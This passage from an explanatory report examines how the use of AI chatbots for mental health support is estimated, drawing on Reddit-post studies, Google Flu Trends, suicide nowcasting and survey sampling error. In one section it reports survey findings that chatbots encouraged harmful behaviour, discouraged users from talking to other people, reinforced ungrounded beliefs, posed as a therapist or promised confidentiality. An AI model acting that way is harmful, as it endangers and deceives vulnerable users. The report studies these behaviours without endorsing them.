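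Zao-Sanders ranked uses of AI from online discussion, mainly on Reddit forums, and did not measure how often people use AI for each purpose. New Savanna's blog post *Therapy/Companionship is currently the top use of generative AI* (2025) quotes the full report, which calls the method "expert-driven curation of public discourse". Each use received a score out of ten for reach, meaning how widely people had adopted it, and another for usefulness. Therapy and companionship, ranked as one use, scored 9 for reach and 7 for usefulness. In testimony to a US House of Representatives committee, Wei (2025) likewise described the ranking as an analysis of online posts, questions and news headlines.

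A ranking of what people discuss would match a ranking of what they do only if every use were equally likely to prompt a post. Suppose a million people use a chatbot to write emails and 100,000 use it to talk about a bereavement. If one in 10,000 of the email writers and one in 100 of the bereaved users mention it on Reddit, there will be 100 posts about email and 1,000 about bereavement. Bereavement would then rank first despite having a tenth of the users. Real differences in people's urge to post could easily be this large, because few people think it worth posting that a chatbot helped with an email. Wei compares the ranking with an analysis of ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80%.

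The choice of categories also affects the ranking. Therapy and companionship share one entry, although a person may want either without the other. If Zao-Sanders had listed them separately, each would have had fewer posts, and another use might have ranked first.

Some of the posts are not about the writer's own use. New Savanna reproduces four of the quotations given for the top entry. In two, people speculate about how lonely people will use AI, and in the third, someone mentions finding a thread about it. Only the fourth writer describes talking to a chatbot, for daily help with a brain injury and family shame. Four quotations are too few to describe the whole collection, but they show that general discussion of the subject could count towards the ranking.

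The ranking supports the claim that emotional uses of AI had become a prominent topic by early 2025 on the forums Zao-Sanders read, but it gives no basis for saying that more people use AI for therapy than for writing.

### From 4.7 million Reddit posts to 5,126

Aghakhani and Rezapour collected every available post, but not the comments, from 47 Reddit communities, covering the period from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to 15 August 2025. Most of the communities centred on specific conditions, such as obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or bipolar disorder.

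To build a list of search terms, the researchers had a language model read 120,000 random posts and pick out those about using AI for support. They drew 146 keywords from the names and phrases in those posts. A model then read every post that contained a keyword, and the researchers compared samples of its decisions with their own.

| Stage | Posts remaining |
|---|---|
| Collected from 47 communities | 4,703,056 |
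| Without deleted, duplicate and very short posts | 3,530,486 |
| Containing at least one of the keywords | 572,734 |
| About using AI for therapy or emotional support | 6,206 |
| Without advertisements and remaining irrelevant posts | 5,126 |

Only 1.1% of the posts containing a keyword were relevant. With such a low positive predictive value, the raw total would have overstated the number of relevant posts about ninetyfold. Aghakhani and Rezapour used a broad keyword list to miss as few relevant posts as possible, and a narrower list would have had a higher positive predictive value. But the figure of 16.7 million may also have come from a broad search. If 1.1% of those posts were relevant, about 180,000 would remain.

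The number of relevant posts is uncertain. The researchers reviewed 100 posts that the model had accepted and 100 that it had rejected, and they refined its instructions until its decisions closely matched their own. But the model rejected more than 566,000 posts. If one in a hundred of those was relevant, it missed about 5,700, nearly as many as it found. A check of 100 rejected posts is too small to rule that out.

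Of the final 5,126 posts, 3,605 described the writer's own use and 1,521 asked for advice or other people's experiences. Emotional support was the most common purpose, at 18.0%. Practical help with organising daily life followed at 12.6%, often for people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or autism. Learning about conditions and coping strategies made up 11.7%, and companionship 9.4%. Where writers compared AI with human therapy, 639 thought AI was worse, 163 thought it was better and 478 saw it as a complement.

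Just over half of the posts (2,637) mentioned a risk or limitation. Dependence was the most common at 14.1%, followed by worsening symptoms at 11.7%, misinformation at 9.6% and privacy at 9.4%. These figures are not rates of harm, because they combine problems people had experienced with problems they worried about, and because people who were content with ChatGPT had little reason to post about it in an anxiety forum. Aghakhani and Rezapour state that such accounts are not evidence of benefit or harm for individuals or populations.

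How satisfied users appear to be depends heavily on the platform studied. Among the TikTok comments Haensch analysed from people who had used AI for support, favourable ones outnumbered unfavourable ones by 15 to 1 (1,417 to 94). In the Reddit posts the ratio was 1.6 to 1 (1,782 to 1,120). The Reddit figure includes people who were only asking about AI, which explains some of the difference. Much of the rest probably reflects who was writing and why. People in a forum for trauma survivors are likely to be more unwell than people scrolling through TikTok, and they often post when something has gone wrong.

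The associations between themes are more useful, though only as hypotheses. People who used AI for companionship were the most likely to mention dependence. Those who used it for reassurance often described a loop in which each answer eased their anxiety for a while and then prompted another question. Clinicians recognise this pattern in anxiety disorders, where reassurance from relatives can keep the worry going. The posts show that some people have the same experience with chatbots, but not how many, or whether these people would have sought reassurance elsewhere.

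### Posts as a source of questions

The best argument for reading posts is that people on Reddit describe what happened to them in their own words and bring up things no researcher had in mind. A survey can measure only what its designers thought to ask about. A pollster who had never heard of reassurance loops, for example, would be unlikely to ask about them.

For *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) collected 3.3 million posts from 33 Reddit communities and used software to narrow them to 2,008 that appeared to mention both AI use and severe distress. They closely read 230 posts and built a codebook, a list of defined themes, with eight broad categories and 27 narrower ones. The themes covered what led people to a chatbot, what it did, how they felt afterwards and what they wished it had done.

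They then turned the themes into survey questions and put these to 202 American adults recruited through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research. All 202 had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year and had reported recent mental health problems. About half had had suicidal thoughts during that year.

The most common reason for turning to AI instead of a person was not wanting to burden or worry someone, which 62.4% selected. Fewer said that they couldn't afford professional help (30.7%) or couldn't get it soon enough (29.2%). Most participants (71.3%) were already in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both. A questionnaire based on the usual explanation, that people use chatbots because they can't get care, could easily have left out the most common reason.

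Posts also helped the researchers ask about harm in more detail. When they asked participants whether their conversations had been harmful or destabilising, 3.0% said this happened often or very often. But 54.0% reported that a chatbot had done at least one of three things: encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an ungrounded belief. Some of the gap arises because the larger figure includes people who had experienced this only rarely. Some participants may also not have considered such behaviour harmful to them. The share reporting at least one of the three was 44.1% among people without recent suicidal thoughts and 66.7% among those with them, a difference that a single general question about harm might not have revealed.

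The survey also captured things the posts had missed. Of the participants, 27.7% had turned to AI because they did not think their concern was serious enough for professional help, a reason absent from the codebook. People who consider their problems minor may also be reluctant to post about them on a forum, and the researchers had selected posts that showed severe distress. The researchers also added three chatbot behaviours that had not come up on Reddit. Two of these, acting like a human therapist and promising confidentiality, were among the three behaviours most closely associated with reliance on AI.

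When three of the coders independently labelled 100 posts, their agreement was 0.56 on the broad categories and 0.48 on the narrower ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Varadarajan and colleagues therefore treat the codebook as a framework for analysis rather than a reliable way to classify posts. Agreement that low would undermine any attempt to count how many Reddit users had each experience. It matters much less for writing survey questions, because participants can say for themselves which experiences they have had.

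## When online signals have tracked illness, and when they have failed

A count of posts can't show how many people use chatbots for support, but it might show whether the number is rising. Epidemiologists have tried to track other health problems this way for about two decades, using web searches as well as posts. Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, is the best-documented attempt because anyone could compare its weekly estimates with official figures.

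### How Google chose its search terms

Each week the CDC publishes the share of visits to a network of American doctors that involve influenza-like illness, but the figures arrive one to two weeks late. In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues described a way to estimate the same share from Google searches with a delay of about a day.

They began with the 50 million most common search queries in the United States between 2003 and 2008. For each query they divided the weekly number of searches by all searches made in the same place that week, so that growth in the use of Google would not look like flu. They then tested how well each query, on its own, could reproduce CDC's figures in each of nine regions, which meant fitting 450 million models of the form

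ln(I ÷ (1 − I)) = α × ln(Q ÷ (1 − Q)) + error.

Here I is the share of doctor visits that involve flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that use the query, and α, estimated from past data, converts one into the other.

The program had no information about which queries concerned flu. It ranked all 50 million by how closely the estimates based on each one matched CDC's figures in weeks left out of the fitting. The researchers then combined the top queries, adding one at a time, and accuracy peaked at 45. All 45 concerned flu, its complications and remedies, or related illnesses. Of the next 55, 19 had nothing to do with flu, such as searches for high school basketball, which rise and fall with the American flu season. Accuracy dropped steeply after the researchers added the 81st query, "oscar nominations".

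The model's flu estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with CDC's figures, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern, over 42 weeks of data not used to build the model. Ginsberg and colleagues still advised against using it to replace ordinary surveillance. They warned that a recall of a popular cold remedy could cause a false alert, and that in a pandemic worried but healthy people might search for flu and inflate the estimates.

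### A missed pandemic and an exaggerated winter

The pandemic came within months, and Google's first error was to underestimate it. A new H1N1 strain, known as swine flu, spread through the United States in spring 2009, but Google's estimates stayed close to their usual level for the season.

Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, compared ten seasons of Google's estimates with official data. For each outbreak they added up the flu-like illness above the normal seasonal level. The table gives Google's total as a percentage of the official one, along with R², the square of the correlation.

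| Outbreak | Google's total, United States | R² | Google's total, New York City | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 3% | 0.91 | 2% | 0.78 |
| Autumn 2009 | 74% | 0.98 | 92% | 0.51 |
| Winter 2012–13 | 268% | 0.90 | 296% | 0.94 |

The national R² never fell below 0.90, although Google's total ranged from one-thirtieth of the official figure to more than two and a half times it. In New York, R² was lowest for autumn 2009 because Google's estimates peaked three weeks early, even though their total was about right and more accurate than in any other period.

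*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, traced the spring failure to changes in what people searched for. Searches about flu complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and their symptoms, made up 48% of the search volume in the original model. During the pandemic, people made fewer of these searches than the amount of illness would have predicted. The season may also have mattered, since people may describe an illness differently in May than in January. Searches for "swine flu" surged, but the model did not use them because they had not tracked flu in earlier years.

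In September 2009 Google switched to a new model with about 160 queries, only 11 of them from the old one, and gave far more weight to flu symptoms. Cook and colleagues report a correlation of 0.945 for the new model in the spring wave, against 0.29 for the old. But Google had used data from that wave to build the new model, so the higher figure shows only that the model fitted data used to build it. In the autumn wave, which was a fairer test, the new model did well nationally but underestimated the total by a quarter.

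The old model's correlation of 0.29 is surprisingly low, given that Olson and colleagues found an R² of 0.91 for much the same months. But Cook and colleagues started about a month earlier and left out the two weeks with the heaviest news coverage. Adding or removing a few weeks can evidently change whether such a signal appears to work.

### Changes to the search engine

Google's overestimate of flu in the winter of 2012–13 was part of a longer run of errors. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. The most common explanation at the time was that alarming news reports had led healthy people to search for flu. That may have added to the error in one winter, but it can't easily explain two years of overestimates.

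Google had also changed its search engine. In June 2011 it announced that it would suggest related searches, so someone who looked up flu might next click on a search for flu treatments. By February 2012 it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Either change could increase flu-related searches even if flu itself did not increase. Outsiders could not confirm that this had happened, because Google never published its list of queries.

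The method of choosing queries was also weak, because the researchers had 50 million candidates and only 1,152 official figures to match them with (128 weeks in nine regions). With that many queries, some will fit by chance, and others because they follow the same seasonal pattern. The original model was therefore partly detecting winter, which helps explain why it missed an outbreak in spring.

From 2009 to 2013, Google's search-based flu estimates were less accurate than a simple projection from the CDC's delayed figures and the usual seasonal pattern. Google's estimates were wrong by an average of 0.49 percentage points, and the projection by 0.31. A model that combined the two and kept correcting for Google's recent errors did best, with an average error of 0.23 points. The searches therefore contained information that the delayed figures lacked, but it was useful only with constant correction.

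In *Twitter* (2014), a reply to other researchers, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues wrote that the problems with Google Flu Trends were not inherent to the field. Google stopped publishing its flu estimates in 2015.

### Trend and level

A high correlation can go with a wildly wrong total because correlation ignores scale. The formula for post counts also works for searches, and a shorter version is

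S = k × N + b,

where S is the count, N is the number of people affected, k is the number of searches or posts counted per affected person, and b is the number of false matches. As long as k and b stay constant, S and N have a correlation of exactly 1, whether each affected person posts once a year or ten times a day. *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance, reports that Google Flu Trends was at first "97% accurate". If that figure comes from the correlation of 0.97, it is a misreading, because a model with that correlation could still double every number.

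An analyst needs k and b to calculate N from S, and neither can be estimated from the signal alone. Google estimated its conversion from CDC data, so the level of its estimates came from doctors' reports. When people's search habits changed, the old conversion no longer applied.

*United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19* explains that Google Trends, Google's public tool for examining searches, gives relative search volume on a scale from 0 to 100. It does not give the number of searches. A score of 100 for "AI therapist" shows when the phrase was most popular within the chosen period, but that peak could represent a few hundred searches or a few million.

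The size of a trend can be wrong too. If 600 of the 1,000 posts found each month are false matches, and the number of users then doubles, the count rises only from 1,000 to 1,400, so an analyst would report growth of 40% instead of 100%. A change in k is more serious, because it can make the count rise while the number of users falls.

### Estimating suicides before the official count

Flu researchers responded to these problems by combining several sources. Choi, Sumner and colleagues (2020), in *Development of a Machine Learning Model Using Multiple, Heterogeneous Data Sources*, applied the same approach to suicide in the United States. National suicide statistics there arrive one to two years late because more than 2,000 medical examiners' and coroners' offices contribute to the death certificates, and investigations take time.

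The researchers collected weekly data on emergency department visits for suicidal thoughts or attempts, calls to a national suicide helpline, and calls to poison centres about deliberate self-harm. They also collected Google and YouTube search data for 42 terms related to suicide, 9.3 million Twitter posts containing any of 38 keywords, and 2.3 million posts from 55 Reddit communities. They tried Tumblr posts, economic indicators and hours of daylight too, but left these out of the final model.

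They built a separate model for each source, using deaths up to 2015 to train it and deaths in 2016 to choose the best version. A neural network then combined the models' estimates. They ran the final test on data from 2017, which they had not used to train or choose the models.

| Data used | Correlation with weekly deaths | Average weekly error | Error in annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past deaths only | 0.76 | 7.5% | 7.8% |
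| Emergency department visits | 0.51 | 4.9% | 0.7% |
| Poison centre calls | 0.70 | 17.1% | 17.5% |
| Helpline calls | 0.49 | 7.3% | 5.5% |
| Google searches | 0.72 | 7.8% | 8.3% |
| YouTube searches | 0.58 | 13.7% | 12.6% |
| Reddit posts | 0.51 | 22.3% | 22.7% |
| Twitter posts | 0.39 | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| All four online sources | 0.63 | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| Past deaths and all health services | 0.83 | 4.4% | 3.0% |
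| Everything | 0.81 | 4.0% | 0.6% |

A model based only on past deaths captured the seasonal pattern of suicide well but underestimated the rise in 2017. Estimates from poison centre calls and Google searches followed weekly changes closely but got the overall level wrong. Estimates from emergency department visits had only a modest correlation with weekly deaths, but their annual rate was almost exact.

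The full model combined these strengths, and its annual error was less than a tenth of the error from past deaths alone. The online data account for only part of this improvement. Adding them to past deaths and health services reduced the annual error from 3.0% to 0.6%, but slightly lowered the correlation. Adding them to past deaths alone reduced the annual error only from 7.8% to 7.7%. Emergency department visits alone estimated the annual rate nearly as well as all the sources together. There was only one test year, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

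The test was retrospective, because the researchers already had the 2017 death data when they compared the models. They expect that anyone using the method in practice will need to retrain it periodically and replace sources as people change platforms and vocabulary.

Patel, Sumner and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting state level suicide fatalities in the united states with realtime data*, tried a similar method in four states. Their combined models estimated the 2018 suicide rate to within 2.8% in Utah and Louisiana, 3.4% in New York and 5.3% in Colorado. But the correlations with weekly deaths were only 0.07 in Utah, 0.06 in Louisiana, 0.48 in New York and 0.22 in Colorado. Another Utah model came within 0.4% of the annual rate with a weekly correlation of zero.

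These estimates were close to the actual level but barely tracked changes in it, the opposite of Google's in 2012–13. This is partly because a state's suicide rate changes little from year to year, so a model can come close by estimating roughly the usual number every week. The weekly counts are also small. Utah has about 13 suicides a week, and chance alone would typically move that number by three or four, so even a perfect measure of risk would correlate weakly with the weekly count.

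### Looking for drug side effects in posts

Drug safety monitoring is closer to the problem of chatbot harm than suicide research is, because it often aims to discover unknown harms, while suicide researchers knew which outcome they wanted to estimate. Patients and doctors report only a fraction of suspected side effects to regulators, so researchers hoped to find some of the unreported ones on social media.

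The largest test of this idea came from WEB-RADR, a European research project. *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection* (Caster, Dietrich and colleagues, 2018) analyzed millions of Twitter and Facebook posts about 75 drugs from March 2012 to March 2015. Software identified the drugs and medical events in each post. The researchers then used a standard drug safety method to find drugs and events that appeared together more often than the overall frequency of each would predict. They ran the same analysis on VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects.

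They checked the results against two lists of known problems: 200 confirmed safety signals and 62 changes to American drug labels. Their main measure was the probability that a method would rank a real side effect above a false one, where guessing would score 0.5. Social media scored between 0.47 and 0.53 on both lists, no better than guessing. VigiBase scored from 0.64 to 0.69 on the first list and from 0.55 to 0.67 on the second. At best, posts gave advance warning of 31 of the 200 confirmed signals, compared with 66 for VigiBase.

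The comparison may have favoured VigiBase somewhat, because companies and regulators find many safety problems through the kind of reports it contains. That advantage would not explain why the social media results were no better than chance. Caster and colleagues concluded that broad searches of Twitter and Facebook perform poorly and should not take resources from other safety work.

They limited that conclusion to broad searches and to the software then available for recognising side effects. The project's recommendations allowed for narrower uses, such as monitoring the misuse of medicines or their effects in pregnancy, where patients may write things they would not tell a doctor.

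Golder, O'Connor and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful. In *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, they reviewed 60 studies that compared social media with another source. Most of the studies recommended social media as a supplement, and some found new or unexpected side effects in posts. The reviewers classified nine of the 60 as having detected side effects earlier in posts than elsewhere. They suggest that the choice of cases and comparison methods may have influenced negative findings such as WEB-RADR's. Those choices could also have influenced the positive findings, and the review did not grade the quality of the studies.

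Posts also tend to describe milder problems. *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?* (Duh, Cremieux and colleagues, 2016) compared reviews on a patient website with reports to the US Food and Drug Administration. For muscle pain linked to the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, 2.5% of the website's reports were serious, compared with 38.2% of the official ones. The people who wrote the reviews were also about ten years younger on average.

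Software for reading posts has improved a great deal since WEB-RADR, but there is still little evidence from real monitoring. *Detecting Adverse Drug Events in Social Media* (Guellil, Berrachedi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 studies and found that 78 used Twitter, only about five used sources in languages other than English, and few had led to practical use. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) reviewed 83 studies of language models in drug safety, including some that used social media. Most tested the models on existing data, and false alarms were common. Better software would reduce the false matches in a count of posts, but it can't capture the experiences of people who never post.

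### Whether chatbot use meets the conditions

The flu and suicide models worked best when researchers had a trusted reference series, meaning regular measurements of what they wanted to estimate, and recalibrated the models often. The models also needed a platform that changed little and a steady relationship between people's behaviour and what they searched for or posted. Chatbot use for mental health support currently meets none of these conditions well.

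No agency publishes weekly or monthly figures on how many people use chatbots for mental health support. RAND has asked young Americans about it twice, with different wording, while Pew and KFF asked adults about different activities. Google fitted its flu model to 1,152 official figures, and the model still partly tracked the winter season instead of flu. With only two survey results, the later one higher, any online signal that grew during 2025 would fit perfectly. Harm has no reference series, so an analyst could not tell whether a rise in alarming posts reflected more harm or more talk about it.

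The platforms also change. TikTok has changed how many hashtags a post can carry and which totals it displays. People's use of search engines is changing too, partly because of chatbots. Someone who would once have typed "signs of depression" into Google may now ask ChatGPT, so the search never appears in Google's data. Chatbot use is itself difficult to track, and it may also have weakened one of the sources for Choi and colleagues' model, which relied partly on searches of this kind.

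The weakest point in inferring chatbot use from posts is probably the link between using and posting. People with flu search because they are ill and want information, but a person who confides in a chatbot has no need to search for anything or tell anyone. Those who post may do so because the experience is new to them. Suppose that users double from one million to two million while the share who post in a given month falls from 2% to 0.5% as the novelty fades. The number of people posting would fall from 20,000 to 10,000. Conversely, news of a lawsuit over a death might double the number of posts in a week when use had not changed.

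Researchers could correct for much of this by recalibrating against a regular poll. If a polling organisation asked the same question every three months, analysts could recalculate how many posts correspond to each percentage point of use. But KFF's estimate of 16% has a margin of error of three points, so a conversion based on one poll of that size could be wrong by almost a fifth in either direction. The posts would also add less than they did for suicide, because death statistics take a year or more to arrive while poll results can be ready within weeks. Anyone who could afford the polls would therefore have little need for the posts.

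Posts may be more useful as an alarm, which does not require an accurate estimate of how common a problem is. Ginsberg and colleagues thought that search data were most valuable for prompting further investigation. If many people began to describe the same unfamiliar problem soon after a company released a new model, researchers could read the posts, ask the company for data and add a question to the next survey. A week with few such posts would be much weaker evidence that nothing was wrong, because people in a severe episode may be too unwell to post about it.

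## Who is in the survey sample

Polls avoid many of the problems of counting posts, but their results describe a country only if the people who answered resemble those who did not. This is a particular worry for surveys about chatbots because most are conducted online, and people who readily fill in online questionnaires may also be more willing to tell ChatGPT about their troubles.

### Coverage and nonresponse

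Suppose the town's health department does not know that 12% of residents use a chatbot for support and runs a survey to estimate the share. It writes to 1,000 people drawn at random from a register of residents. The survey can't reach people who moved in last week because they are not on the register, and any difference between them and other residents causes **coverage error**. Of the 1,000 who receive the letter, 400 ignore it, and if they differ from the 600 who reply, the result is **nonresponse error**.

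The same formula gives the size of either error:

error = share missing × (rate among those who answered − rate among those missing).

If 15% of the 600 use a chatbot for support but only 7.5% of the other 400 do, the department would report 15% when the true figure is 12%. The error of three percentage points is 40% of the 7.5-point gap between the two groups. The department could not correct it because it would never learn the rate among the 400.

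The department has drawn a **probability sample**, in which researchers choose people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. In an **opt-in sample**, people sign themselves up, usually for payment. A commercial opt-in panel could supply 1,000 answers by the evening, but nobody knows how likely each resident was to join it. A news item from Jesus College, Oxford compares sampling to tasting soup. A spoonful is enough to judge the salt in a pot of any size if the cook has stirred it well, and choosing people at random is the equivalent of stirring.

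People selected at random for a survey can still decline to answer. RAND surveyed young people from panels that recruit random households, and about half of those it contacted in early 2025 did not respond. Other households had presumably already refused to join the panels. McBain and colleagues also limit the survey's findings to English speakers with internet access.

### What weighting corrects

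Pollsters adjust an unbalanced sample by weighting it. If 80% of respondents are under 50 in a country where half of adults are, each younger person's answer counts as 0.625 of an answer and each older person's as 2.5. This works if the respondents in each age group are like the rest of that group.

In the invented example below, 15% of adults use a chatbot for support. Both panels have too many members under 50. In panel B, users are also twice as likely as non-users of the same age to take part.

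| | Users among under-50s | Users among those 50 and over | Unweighted result | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 24% | 6% | | 15% |
| Panel A | 24% | 6% | 20.4% | 15% |
| Panel B | 38.7% | 11.3% | 33.2% | 25% |

Weighting fully corrects panel A's result. It lowers panel B's result by eight points, which still leaves it ten points too high. Adding education to the weights would not help if users were also twice as likely as non-users to take part among both graduates and non-graduates.

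Online panels are likely to show this pattern because their members tend to spend a lot of time on screens and are probably quicker than other people of the same age and education to try new software. Someone who joins a panel to earn money from short online tasks may well use ChatGPT for some of them.

Pollsters could remove part of this error by asking whether people use chatbots and weighting the sample so that its share of users matches that in a good probability survey. If 80% of a panel use chatbots and a third of those users seek support from them, the unweighted figure is 27%. If only 49% of the population use chatbots, as Pew found in the United States, the weighted figure would be 16%. The remaining error would come from any difference between the panel's chatbot users and other chatbot users.

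### Meng's identity

In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula for the exact error of any sample, random or not. Its derivation here starts with two numbers for each adult in the country, Y and R. Y is 1 if the person uses a chatbot for support, R is 1 if the person's answers are in the survey, and each is otherwise 0. The average of Y is the true rate of use, and the average of R is f, the share of the population in the sample.

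The survey's result is the number of users who responded divided by the number of people who responded. Dividing both by the size of the population gives

survey result = average of (R × Y) ÷ f.

Subtracting the true rate gives the error:

error = [average of (R × Y) − f × average of Y] ÷ f.

The part in square brackets is the covariance of R and Y, a measure of how far responding and using a chatbot go together. A covariance equals the correlation, ρ, multiplied by the standard deviations of the two variables. The standard deviation of R is √(f × (1 − f)), because R is always 0 or 1. Writing σ for the standard deviation of Y and dividing by f gives

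error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ.

The error equals the correlation between whether people respond and what they would answer, multiplied by the spread of the answers and by a factor that grows as the sample covers less of the population.

Suppose a country has 250 million adults, of whom 15% use a chatbot for support, and an online poll collects 25,000 answers. Then f is 0.0001, the middle term is almost exactly 100, and σ is √(0.15 × 0.85), or 0.357. With a correlation of 0.0031, the error is

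0.0031 × 100 × 0.357 = 0.11.

The poll would report 26% instead of 15%. With 25,000 answers its stated margin of error would be about half a point.

About 1.7 in every 10,000 users took part in the poll, compared with 0.9 in every 10,000 non-users, so users were nearly twice as likely to be in the sample. The correlation between use and participation is only 0.0031 because so few people in either group responded.

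Even a random sample has a small correlation by chance, typically about 1 ÷ √N, where N is the population size. For 250 million people, that is 0.00006, about a fiftieth of the correlation in the online poll. The resulting error is about 0.2 points, the usual standard error for a random sample of 25,000.

The identity also gives an **effective sample size**, the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would typically be as far off:

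effective sample size = σ² ÷ error².

For the invented poll, this is about 10. Collecting ten times as many answers from the same panel would not improve it if users were still twice as likely to take part. The margin of error would shrink to less than 0.2 points, but around the same wrong figure.

### A quarter of a million answers about vaccination

Pollsters rarely learn how wrong they were, except after elections. Researchers could also check survey results during the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, because the CDC was compiling counts of the doses given. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared those counts with three surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a first dose.

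Facebook invited a random selection of its users to the Delphi–Facebook survey. The Census Bureau sent emails and text messages to people at randomly chosen addresses for its Household Pulse survey. The news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos surveyed members of a panel that Ipsos had recruited from random addresses. The table gives each survey's error by mid-May 2021 and the effective sample size calculated from it, with σ² set to 0.24 because about 60% of adults had received a dose.

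| Survey | Responses | Error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | About 250,000 a week | 17 points | 8 |
| Household Pulse | About 75,000 a week | 14 points | 12 |
| Axios–Ipsos | About 1,000 per poll | 4.2 points | 140 |

An article from Harvard (2021) similarly puts the Delphi–Facebook survey's effective size in April at less than 10, a reduction of 99.99%. The survey's correlation in mid-May works out at about 0.011. A conventional margin of error for 250,000 answers is about 0.2 points, so the survey's size would have given readers great confidence in a figure that was off by 17 points.

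Both large surveys invited people at random rather than letting anyone opt in, but Delphi–Facebook could invite only people on Facebook, and Household Pulse only people whose contact details the Census Bureau held. Most of those invited to either survey did not answer. Weighting did not make either survey accurate. The Delphi–Facebook weights covered age and sex but not education or race. The Household Pulse weights covered all four, yet that survey was still off by 14 points. Vaccinated people must have been more willing to respond than unvaccinated people who matched them on those characteristics.

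The smaller poll was more accurate mainly because Ipsos took more care to recruit a representative sample of 1,000 people. According to Harvard, Ipsos gave tablets with internet access to panel members who were offline, and it accounted for political party as well as education, race and ethnicity. Party mattered because Republicans were less likely to be vaccinated. The poll's error of 4.2 points was still larger than the three or so that chance would normally produce with 1,000 people. If chatbot use had the same correlation with responding as vaccination did, a poll of that size that found 16% using chatbots for support would be off by about three points.

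There is no official count of chatbot use to compare surveys with, so nobody can calculate the correlation directly. But the review by Bodner and colleagues shows that estimates from large surveys differ widely. Average use was 37% in surveys of up to 1,500 people, 23% in larger ones of up to 5,000, and 38% in those above 5,000. The three surveys with more than 10,000 respondents gave 23%, 36% and 54%. Differences in the questions and the groups surveyed explain some of this spread, but chance explains almost none of it. The review weighted surveys by size to reach its estimate of 27%, which makes sense when chance is the main source of error. Here it gives the most influence to three surveys whose size is little indication of their accuracy.

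### Polls with and without identity checks

Bodner and colleagues also divided the surveys by whether the pollster had verified who was answering. Use averaged 19% in the five surveys that had done so, and 35.8% in 14 that had not or did not say. The two groups differ in many other ways, so this gap does not establish that bogus respondents raise the figure, though the review warns that programs may be answering some online surveys.

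The five surveys with checks found 16% (KFF), 15% (the Bipartisan Policy Center), 12% (Common Sense Media's survey of teenagers), 5% (428 students at an American university) and 47% (107 members of the public who answered a survey about AI in mental health care). Without the 47%, the average would be 12%. The other group includes the 88% for Indian students who turn to AI in times of stress, the 49% for language model users with a mental health condition, and the 36% of parents who reported on their children. None of these would be comparable with KFF's 16% even if every respondent's identity had been verified.

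The division is also uncertain. The review's table lists only four surveys as having made no check and nine as "unspecified". RAND's survey, which found 13.1%, is one of the nine, although its respondents came from panels that recruit at known addresses. Moving it to the group with checks would widen the gap slightly, to about 18% against 37%. But a Canadian online survey of 4,666 adults, also "unspecified", found only 10%, less than any of the three national surveys with checks.

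Surveys that check identity also tend to have better sampling. KFF and Common Sense Media both used panels recruited largely or wholly at random, and a company that recruits people by address also learns who they are. Their lower figures could therefore come from random selection, the identity checks, or narrower questions. A pollster could measure the effect of the checks alone by giving the same questionnaire to everyone in an opt-in panel and verifying the identity of a random half.

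### What "nationally representative" means

Ueda and colleagues recruited their 1,805 respondents through Connect, a paid panel run by CloudResearch. They set quotas to match census estimates for sex, age, race and ethnicity. They nevertheless write that the sample "should not be considered nationally representative", since panel members may differ from other people in ways the quotas do not cover.

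The sample probably over-represents people with experience of therapy. Of the respondents, 70% had seen a mental health professional at some time, and 22% were seeing one when they answered. The invitation described a survey about seeking help for mental health and did not mention AI, so it would not have attracted AI enthusiasts in particular, but it may well have attracted people who had been in therapy.

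Respondents who had seen a professional were more likely to use AI for mental health in a typical week (511 of 1,267, or 40%) than those who never had (127 of 538, or 24%). If only 40% of Americans aged 18 to 49 had ever seen a professional, weighting the sample to match would lower the overall figure from 35% to 30%. Weighting by education would make much less difference. Although 62% of the sample had a college degree, graduates and non-graduates were about equally likely to use AI this way after adjustment for other characteristics.

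Even 30% is well above what KFF found. With the age mix of Ueda and colleagues' sample, KFF's results for younger and middle-aged adults would give about 22% for a whole year. A rule that follows from the definition of odds shows how large a difference in taking part would be needed to explain this:

odds of use in the sample = odds of use in the population × how many times likelier users are to take part.

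If the two surveys had measured the same thing, users would have to have been twice as likely as non-users to join Ueda and colleagues' sample, which is quite possible for a paid online panel. The same calculation for George Mason University's 53.6%, with KFF's 16% as the true figure, gives a factor of six. Sampling alone is unlikely to have produced so large a factor, so the poll's loose wording probably contributed.

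Yet Bodner and colleagues list the George Mason poll as a nationally representative sample, though it drew on a source similar to Ueda and colleagues' and had fewer than a third as many respondents. They also list Mental Health UK's poll, with its figure of 37%, as nationally representative, while giving its survey method as "unspecified". They count a survey of 499 people from the paid service Prolific as generalisable too, and note that it has led to estimates of millions of users.

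"Nationally representative" can mean two different things. RAND uses it for samples that began with random selection. For an opt-in poll, it generally means that the respondents match the population on a few characteristics, such as age, sex and region. A sample can match on all of these and still have twice the population's share of chatbot users. The warning that Ueda and colleagues attach to their percentages does not mean the figures are less accurate than those of similar polls.

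### One in three young adults

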